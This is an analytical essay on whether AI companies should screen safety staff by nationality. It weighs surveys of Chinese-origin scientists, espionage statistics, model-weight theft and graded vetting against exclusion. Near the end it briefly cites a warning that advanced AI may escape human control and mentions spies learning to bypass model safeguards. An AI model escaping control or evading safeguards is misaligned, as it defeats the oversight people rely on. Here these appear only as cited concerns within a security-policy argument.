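Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 and received 1,304 responses. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal liability for mistakes on the forms. Junior faculty were especially likely to consider leaving.

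The survey probably exaggerates the problem, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has a full list of such scientists to sample from, and frightened people had more reason to respond. Many who thought about leaving may never do so. The survey also can't separate the Initiative's effect from other causes, since 65% of respondents named anti-Asian hatred and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe.

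*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a separate 2021 survey by Lee and Li of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly, and most of these gave the China Initiative as a reason.

Publication records don't depend on who answers a survey. Xie and colleagues tracked authors' affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to see how many scientists of Chinese origin moved back to China. The number was already rising steadily before 2018 and rose faster afterwards in most fields. Without a comparison group, they could not separate the Initiative's effect on this acceleration from that of China's growing investment in science. Returnees were still a very small share of these scientists.

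Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied what happened after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities in August 2018 to look into undisclosed foreign funding. They compared changes in publications and citations between 35,140 US life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. They found that the scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2% fewer papers than they otherwise would have, and that citations of their work fell by about 10%.

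The drop began in 2019, so the pandemic did not start it, though China's long border closure may have made it worse. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers were of lower quality or other scientists had become reluctant to cite them. They chose their group by collaboration, not ethnicity, and fewer than a third of the scientists were of Asian heritage. Biologists with grants may react differently from AI engineers with company salaries.

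*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence on who applies. It uses online CVs and publication records across science and engineering, and infers ethnicity from names. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing, which could equally mean a move to industry or a ruined career.

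These changes began two years before the China Initiative, so it cannot have caused all of them. Flynn and colleagues attribute them to a general sense of hostility, partly because they also affected ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China. A government could therefore drop a formal restriction and still not get the applicants back. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and errors in guessing ethnicity from names probably make its estimates less precise.

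Its results are for science as a whole. It also cites Sim and Hong (2025), who found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in private American companies responded to the tensions by working harder. Working harder may be the safest response to suspicion for someone whose visa depends on an employer. An AI company could therefore see no drop in its Chinese employees' output and still be losing future applicants.

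### Who stays and who no longer comes

The share of AI researchers who have actually left appears much smaller than the 61% who had thought of leaving. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. The sample is small and covers people who were already successful. The data also would not show whether some of those who stayed had been kept off sensitive projects.

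A few departures can still matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, which many American start-ups now build on.

Fewer people seem to be coming to America in the first place, since the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who work in China roughly doubled between 2019 and 2025. The Economist attributes this partly to better Chinese universities and to a state programme called Qiming, which offers returning researchers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), large grants and help with housing. It also cites Purdue University, which withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China. The three-year cap that NIST staff described would have closed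 another route for such students if NIST had imposed it.

The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors who earned a graduate degree abroad and then returned home rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. American limits on safety jobs can explain very little of this rise, since they affect few jobs and the June 2026 order came later. But a Chinese doctoral student choosing between a safety team in San Francisco and a laboratory in Beijing now has more reasons to choose Beijing, and the risk of being shut out of the most interesting work may be another.

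### China's limits on travel

China has begun to restrict travel by the same people. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies now require some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The report, carried in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relies on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the ministry responsible replied to requests for comment. The sources said officials choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer. The number affected is unknown.

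China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. In 2025 the authorities also told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not ban such visits. Some AI engineers at private companies already had to report their trips.

The immediate effect is that AI safety employers find it harder to recruit some of the most experienced engineers in China, or even to meet them at a conference. This would be true even if America and Britain had no limits of their own, so it should not count as a loss caused by their limits. It also means a country could gain less by relaxing its rules.

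China's travel limits may also push people towards the West. An engineer who hopes to work abroad now has a reason to leave early, before officials consider her important enough to put on the list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that Chinese researchers already abroad may think twice about going home. Those who leave early would be young and arrive on student or work visas, so American limits on safety jobs would apply to them for years.

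## The argument for screening by nationality, premise by premise

Losing foreign candidates could be worth it if excluding them prevented enough theft, and some American politicians think it would. In January 2026 eleven Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Department of Energy to bar Chinese nationals from its national laboratories to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that relies on them. The Office of Senator James Lankford's *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals* reproduces their letter. Han reported in the South China Morning Post that Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the department, had proposed a "default" ban to a Senate committee. Such a ban would presumably allow exceptions.

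Both proposals concern government laboratories, but in April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and which roles, if any, it closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators did not say that companies should close any roles to Chinese nationals.

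None of these politicians has set out a full case for screening AI safety staff by nationality, but their points fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. Some safety staff can reach things whose theft would do grave harm.
2. Foreign states recruit or coerce insiders to get such things.
3. Nationality predicts that risk well enough to act on.
4. Excluding people by nationality cuts the risk better than other measures.
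5. The harm prevented is greater than the loss of talent.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Just Security, for example, accepts that foreign staff in sensitive jobs pose a real risk but opposes excluding them.

### What a thief could take

Banks and Grassley give the best short case for worrying about theft of model weights. They write that stealing weights is more like stealing a finished AI product than a blueprint, and that a thief can send the weights to China over a network.

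Harris and Harris (2025) make a stronger claim in *America's Superintelligence Project*, describing a scenario in which an American company comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and China copies the work, sabotages the company and finishes first. Harris and Harris, who run the American firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers and intelligence professionals. Many of their sources are anonymous, and the public version has passages blacked out, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

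Historical evidence suggests that a few secrets can be worth a great deal. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched reports from East German spies to the West German industries they came from. They estimated that without this spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. Nowrasteh (2021), summarising their work in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, adds that a small number of high-quality reports produced most of the gain. One well-placed insider could therefore matter more than dozens of others.

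The gains eventually fell to almost nothing because the stolen technology had become too advanced for East German factories to use. Chinese AI companies would not have this difficulty, since Harris and Harris consider them serious contenders even without espionage. But a strong competitor saves less time by stealing, because it would soon have developed the technology itself.

This premise is true of an interpretability researcher with direct access to unreleased weights, but not of someone who studies only released models. The argument can therefore justify at most a list of restricted posts, not a rule for all safety staff. It gives even less support to the senators' proposal, which would deny Chinese nationals "any" information at the laboratories.

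### How states recruit insiders

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that American AI companies are now prime targets for spies. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would be looking at "frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms.

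Some recruiters offer money or status. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a paper for the think tank ITIF, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage and says they are recruited partly through talent programmes such as Thousand Talents.

Others use personal relationships. An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times that a woman approached him at a New York gym and claimed to come from a town near where he grew up in California. He reported her, and Google's security staff later told him she was probably a spy. A member of that security team estimated that suspected cases of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's investigation, adds that the threat comes from Russia, Persian Gulf states and commercial competitors as well.

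Coercion is the method most relevant to nationality. Harris and Harris say that the Chinese Communist Party uses people with family, financial and other ties to mainland China as sources. Banks and Grassley, citing an April 2025 report, say that the Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* reports that a security analyst told the Financial Times in 2024 that ties to certain countries can leave people open to exploitation "even if they do not want to cause the company harm".

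But an official can threaten an engineer's parents whether or not the engineer holds a Chinese passport. Harris and Harris say explicitly that the people China uses include US citizens. Applicant D, the American born in China, has parents there and is exposed to this pressure. A Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Vancouver may be much less exposed. If coercion through relatives is the main danger, an employer should ask where a candidate's relatives live, because citizenship is only a rough guide to that.

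Advocates' second argument does depend on citizenship. The senators who wrote to the Energy Department maintain that Chinese law obliges all citizens to support the country's intelligence work, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. That duty would distinguish applicants A and B, who are Chinese citizens, from D, who presumably lost Chinese nationality on becoming American. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Chinese courts cannot enforce the duty in San Francisco. China could punish someone who returned or put pressure on relatives in China, but the danger would then again be coercion.

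Nobody has shown publicly how often any of this succeeds at AI companies. Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American ones. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage to benefit China, but in August the judge threw out those convictions for lack of evidence, leaving only those for trade secret theft. Advocates can fairly answer that the United States hasn't looked very hard. The Trump administration disbanded a strike force against technology theft that had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to IANS.

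That answer creates a problem for the rest of the argument, because if most spies are never caught, records of the few who were caught are a poor guide to the nationality of the others.

### How well nationality predicts spying

A hypothetical AI company has 2,000 staff, 400 of them from one country. Four of the 2,000 are spies, including three from that country.

Of the 400 people from the country, 3 are spies, a rate of 0.75%. Of the other 1,600, 1 is a spy, a rate of 0.0625%. People from the country are therefore 12 times as likely to be spies, which is a strong statistical link. But 397 of the 400 are innocent, so a manager who suspects one of them at random will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

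Here 75% of the spies come from the country, but only 0.75% of the people from the country are spies. Both are true because spies are so rare. People often confuse these two percentages. A detective who already knows that there is a spy can use the first, but an employer deciding whether to hire someone needs the second.

An email from the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for lower immigration, is an example of this confusion. It argues against admitting so many Chinese students by citing Justice Department reports that more than 90% of cases alleging economic espionage for a state from 2011 to 2018 involved China. That figure is the share of cases in which China allegedly benefited, whatever the nationality of the accused. It doesn't measure how many of the about 317,000 Chinese students in American universities at the time were spying.

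Nowrasteh, of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours liberal immigration, gives the best available figures for rates of spying. His database covers 1,485 people identified as having spied, or committed related offences, on American soil from 1990 to 2019. He left out hacking from abroad because immigration rules can't affect it. The table's last column divides each group's yearly rate by that of native-born Americans.

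| Group | Identified spies, 1990–2019 | Yearly chance that a member was an identified spy | Compared with native-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born Americans | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 |
| All foreign-born people | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 6 |
| People born in China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 32 |

The Cato Institute puts the figure for everyone in the country at about 1 in 6.5 million. The yearly rate for people born in China comes from Nowrasteh's article on Chinese espionage.

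The gap in these numbers is wider than the invented company's, which on its face supports the advocates. But known spies are also rare. At the rate for people born in China, a company with 400 such employees would expect one identified spy about every thousand years. The true rate at AI companies must be higher, because they are far more tempting targets than the average workplace and many spies escape notice. If it were a hundred times higher, about one in 400 such employees would turn out to be a spy over ten years. It would have to be about 300 times higher to match the invented company's 3 in 400.

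Several features of the data make the 32-fold gap an unreliable guide to AI jobs.

- Most of the offences were nothing like stealing AI secrets. The government was the victim in 83.3% of cases, and arms-export offences made up more than 65.7% of those, which is over half of the whole database. Many of the 172 people born in Mexico had mainly sold weapons to drug cartels. Private firms were the victims in only 16.3% of cases, or about 240 over thirty years.
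- The rates compare whole populations. A retired teacher and a chip designer both count, though only the designer has much to steal. Immigrants from China are probably more likely than other Americans to work in technology and research, so part of the gap may come from their jobs.
- The database records birthplace. It puts D in the same group as A, although a nationality rule would treat them differently.
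- Caught spies may differ from the rest. Nowrasteh thinks that China relies on many amateurs who know their field but not how to steal, so more of them get caught. Trained agents from Russia or elsewhere might appear less often in the records because they are better at hiding.

Nowrasteh also counts 276 people who spied for China. Only 184 people in the whole database were born there, so a rule against people born in China would have missed at least 92 of the 276, or a third.

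Investigators' choices affect the records too. Police find more offenders in the groups they watch most closely, and from late 2018 the Justice Department's China Initiative focused investigators on scientists with Chinese ties. Most of its prosecutions of academics concerned undisclosed links rather than spying. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) states that the government charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with espionage and then dropped nearly all the charges. That wording overstates how many faced espionage charges, but the collapse of so many cases suggests that investigators were too quick to suspect scientists of Chinese origin.

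Investigators' bias can hardly explain a 32-fold gap by itself, and only the last year or so of Nowrasteh's data overlaps with the China Initiative. A fair reading is that being born in China did go with a higher rate of known offences, that nobody knows how much higher it is among AI engineers, and that the rate for any one person is very low. According to MeriTalk, the FBI has said that its adversary is not "the Chinese people".

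An employer would also have to decide which countries to include. OpenAI's most prominent suspect is Saudi, and neither the senators' letter nor Dabbar's proposal would have covered him. Adding Russia and the Gulf states would cover the other governments IANS names, but with each addition the company would lose more innocent people for each likely spy it excluded.

### Whether exclusion beats graded vetting

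If managers at the invented company dismiss all 400 people from the suspect country, they remove three spies and 397 innocent people, or about 132 innocent people for each spy. One spy remains among the other staff. The company must also fill 400 jobs, and if the replacements spy at the same rate as the other staff, there is a bit more than a one-in-five chance that they include another spy.

How much exclusion helps depends on the company's other defences. If each spy has a 50% chance of stealing the weights, excluding three of four spies cuts the chance of at least one theft from 94% to 50%. If good controls lower each spy's chance to 10%, the same exclusion cuts it from 34% to 10%. Exclusion makes a real difference in both cases, but good controls alone leave a lower risk (34%) than exclusion alone (50%).

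A foreign government can also steal the technology by hacking, without a spy. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, describes two decades of Chinese hacking, including the theft of US government personnel records and of Equifax credit data on about half of all Americans. Those files could help a foreign intelligence service find citizens with money troubles to bribe. Chinese intelligence has also looked for recruits through fake job sites. In June 2026 the FBI seized 13 web domains that, according to FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), were used to recruit unwitting Americans.

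Another method, distillation, trains a new model on a stronger model's answers and requires only customer access to the stronger model. Semafor reports that the Trump administration has accused China of using distillation on an industrial scale. None of these routes depends on the nationality of a company's staff. If Tromblay is right that insiders do the most damage, closing the insider route still matters most, but a ban on one nationality closes only part of it.

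The main rival proposal is Just Security's graded vetting. Most staff would get a simple status check, people who work with unreleased models or run dangerous tests would get a closer review of their foreign ties, and the few who could move model weights would face continuing scrutiny.

The closer review uses the "substantive contacts" test from ITAR, the military export code. That test considers travel, continuing contacts and business ties instead of nationality alone. Under the Just Security proposal, a person's contacts and conduct would decide the outcome.

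Suppose that 1,800 of the invented company's staff hold ordinary jobs, 180 work with unreleased models or run dangerous tests, and 20 could move model weights. If the 400 people from the suspect country are spread evenly across these tiers, 40 of them are in the upper two. The company would closely review all 200 people in those two tiers, and 360 of the 400 would carry on as before.

The effect of a review depends on its accuracy, and nobody has published error rates for vetting at an AI company. So the next table assumes a check that catches half of all spies and flags 5% of innocent people, whatever their origin.

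| Policy | Spies stopped, out of 4 | Innocent people affected | Innocent people per spy stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone from the country | 3 | 397 | 132 |
| Check all 2,000 staff | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Check only the 400 from the country | 1.5 | 20 | 13 |

The best argument for exclusion is that it stops the most spies, and a company that thinks a single theft would be a disaster might care about nothing else. But the check affects far fewer innocent people, and less severely, since a flagged employee can answer questions or move to another project instead of losing the job.

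The last row shows that nationality helps most in choosing whom to check first. But checking by nationality leaves the fourth spy unchecked, and a foreign service that learned of the rule would look for recruits among the other 1,600. American law might also forbid the rule, since closer scrutiny of people from one country affects the terms on which they work.

The substantive-contacts test would not treat everyone alike in practice either. Someone who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The test would probably flag most of the 400 and few of their colleagues, so it would flag many more innocent people from the country than assumed in the table. It is still better than a ban, because a flag leads to a conversation. It can also flag people a citizenship rule would miss, such as D or an American with business debts in Moscow.

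The senators argue that vetting cannot work, for three reasons. The first is the number of people to vet. The Energy Department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to the laboratories in fiscal year 2024, not counting green-card holders, and the senators say its counterintelligence office cannot keep up. This is believable given that the Pentagon had two people to oversee more than 27,000 research awards, according to Military Times. The Pentagon now plans to use automated screening. David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that investigates people for US clearances, says such tools should support human analysts. University officials complain that AI-assisted reviews have already led to false conclusions about work with China.

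A private company has a smaller problem. In the invented case, it needs 200 close reviews. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $2 million, about what five engineers earn at the salary OpenAI paid Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging its conference room. Losing 397 innocent colleagues would cost far more. An evaluator with ten staff would find the reviews harder to afford and might need government help.

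The senators also say that China hides people's links to the Communist Party, so vetting will miss them. This is a serious objection, because nationality is easier to verify than personal ties, and checks that depend on honest answers work badly on people who lie. But applicants with false identities can get past a nationality rule too, and according to Constantin, Anthropic has already encountered such applicants.

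The last objection from supporters of nationality screening is that China can later compel a scientist who was honest when hired. *How hostile nations use US legal residency to spy*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, similarly argues that immigrants who decide to spy after they arrive are especially hard to detect. No hiring check can find an intention that doesn't exist yet. Continuing checks can sometimes detect the change. When they don't, a rule that nobody may copy model weights alone still limits the damage, because a threatened engineer would need a colleague's help to do what was demanded.

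A nationality rule deals with later compulsion among the people it excludes, but not among everyone else. The company needs the remaining staff to report concerns, as the Google engineer who grew up in California did when he thought that something "felt off" and told security. Staff who expect suspicion because of their origin are less likely to do that. An engineer whose father the police have just visited in Wuhan will only report it if she believes that the company will help her and not simply remove her.

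A company can also divide the work, putting research it means to publish in projects open to anyone, and unreleased models and dangerous results in separate ones. Just Security's suggestion of keeping some Chinese staff off weapons tests is a narrower version of this.

Dividing the work this way protects secrets without excluding anyone from the company, but it keeps colleagues from discussing the closed projects casually. The newest models tend to raise the most interesting safety questions, so someone confined to the open side for years would fall behind and might leave.

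### Whether the gain is worth the talent

Nowrasteh weighed the costs and benefits of immigration as a whole and concluded that the harm from foreign-born spies is too small to justify a ban on travel and immigration from China, but large enough to justify continuing to exclude individuals who pose a threat. His conclusion does not settle whether AI companies should screen by nationality, because a rule covering only the custodians of model weights might exclude four people, while an immigration ban excludes millions who have no access to secrets.

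The advocates need to show that a spy would do more damage than is lost by excluding innocent people. In the invented company, exclusion shuts out 132 innocent people for each spy it stops. If losing each of them costs $1 million in work that nobody else does as well, a spy's expected damage must exceed $132 million for exclusion to be worthwhile. If only one person in 400 is a spy, as in the estimate above, the threshold is about $400 million.

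The theft of a leading model could easily do more damage than that. But exclusion should get credit only for preventing harm that other precautions would not. Suppose that controlled computers and a two-person rule stop nine thefts in ten. To justify exclusion, the damage from a successful theft would then have to exceed about $1.3 billion in the first case and $4 billion in the second. Damage on that scale is still conceivable for stolen weights, but not for an unpublished test of whether a chatbot tells the truth.

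Advocates can reply that such calculations are irrelevant, because losing the lead in superintelligence to China would be a harm that cannot sensibly be priced. If so, even a small reduction in that risk would justify losing a lot of talent. But the same reasoning applies to the safety staff whom the rule excludes. Harris and Harris themselves warn that advanced AI may escape human control. If that would be as bad as they fear, the harm of losing the only researcher who would have noticed the fault that led to it would be just as impossible to price.

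Excluding someone from a safety job can do a different kind of harm from excluding someone from another sensitive job at an AI company. A company that excludes a chip engineer loses some speed, but one that excludes a good evaluator may release a model with a danger that she would have found. The size of that loss depends on who replaces the evaluator, and specialist posts have the fewest replacements.

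People excluded from these jobs also go to work elsewhere. MeriTalk cites a private intelligence report which found that 162 Chinese nationals returned to Chinese universities and research institutes between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Advocates of screening see this as a leak, and some of those scientists surely took useful knowledge home. But leaving is legal and isn't evidence of theft, and a rule that pushes more researchers to China also sends China some of the knowledge the rule is meant to protect.

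### An alignment researcher and a weapons tester

Suppose applicant A, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, wants to study why models deceive their users. A will use models that anyone can download, and will publish the results. A spy in this job could steal almost nothing, so the argument fails at its first premise, however well nationality predicts spying. The company needs only the ordinary check of status and sanctions lists.

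The answer changes if the same project later requires access to the internals of an unreleased model. The company could first review A's foreign contacts, then let A work through an interface that limits how much data can leave. Excluding A would still add some protection, since no interface is perfect, but much less than at a company that let researchers copy the weights to their laptops.

Such controls give less protection when staff test a model for weapons knowledge, because testers must read the dangerous answers and could describe them to somebody a year later. The case for choosing people very carefully is stronger for this work.

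This doesn't make nationality the right basis for the choice. The danger from a stolen weapons procedure depends on who receives it. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and would presumably learn little from a chatbot's account of them. A terrorist group, or a state with no weapons programme, would learn much more, and a ban on Chinese nationals does nothing about sympathisers of either. A Chinese spy could still learn how to get past the model's safeguards, but that is as much a reason for care with anyone else who might sell that knowledge as it is with A.

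Export law gives a firmer reason to keep A from seeing the raw answers, because the company should expect a refusal if sharing them with A requires an ITAR licence. This legal obstacle has no bearing on A's honesty. It also isn't a general ban, because A could still design the questions and B could read the answers.

B and D would both face the closer review of foreign ties, as would an American-born colleague with the same access. If the reviewers learned that officials had recently visited D's parents, they could take D off the test for a while without dismissing D. They would then need someone else who can judge the chemistry, and that person would be hard to find when only ten qualified people apply.
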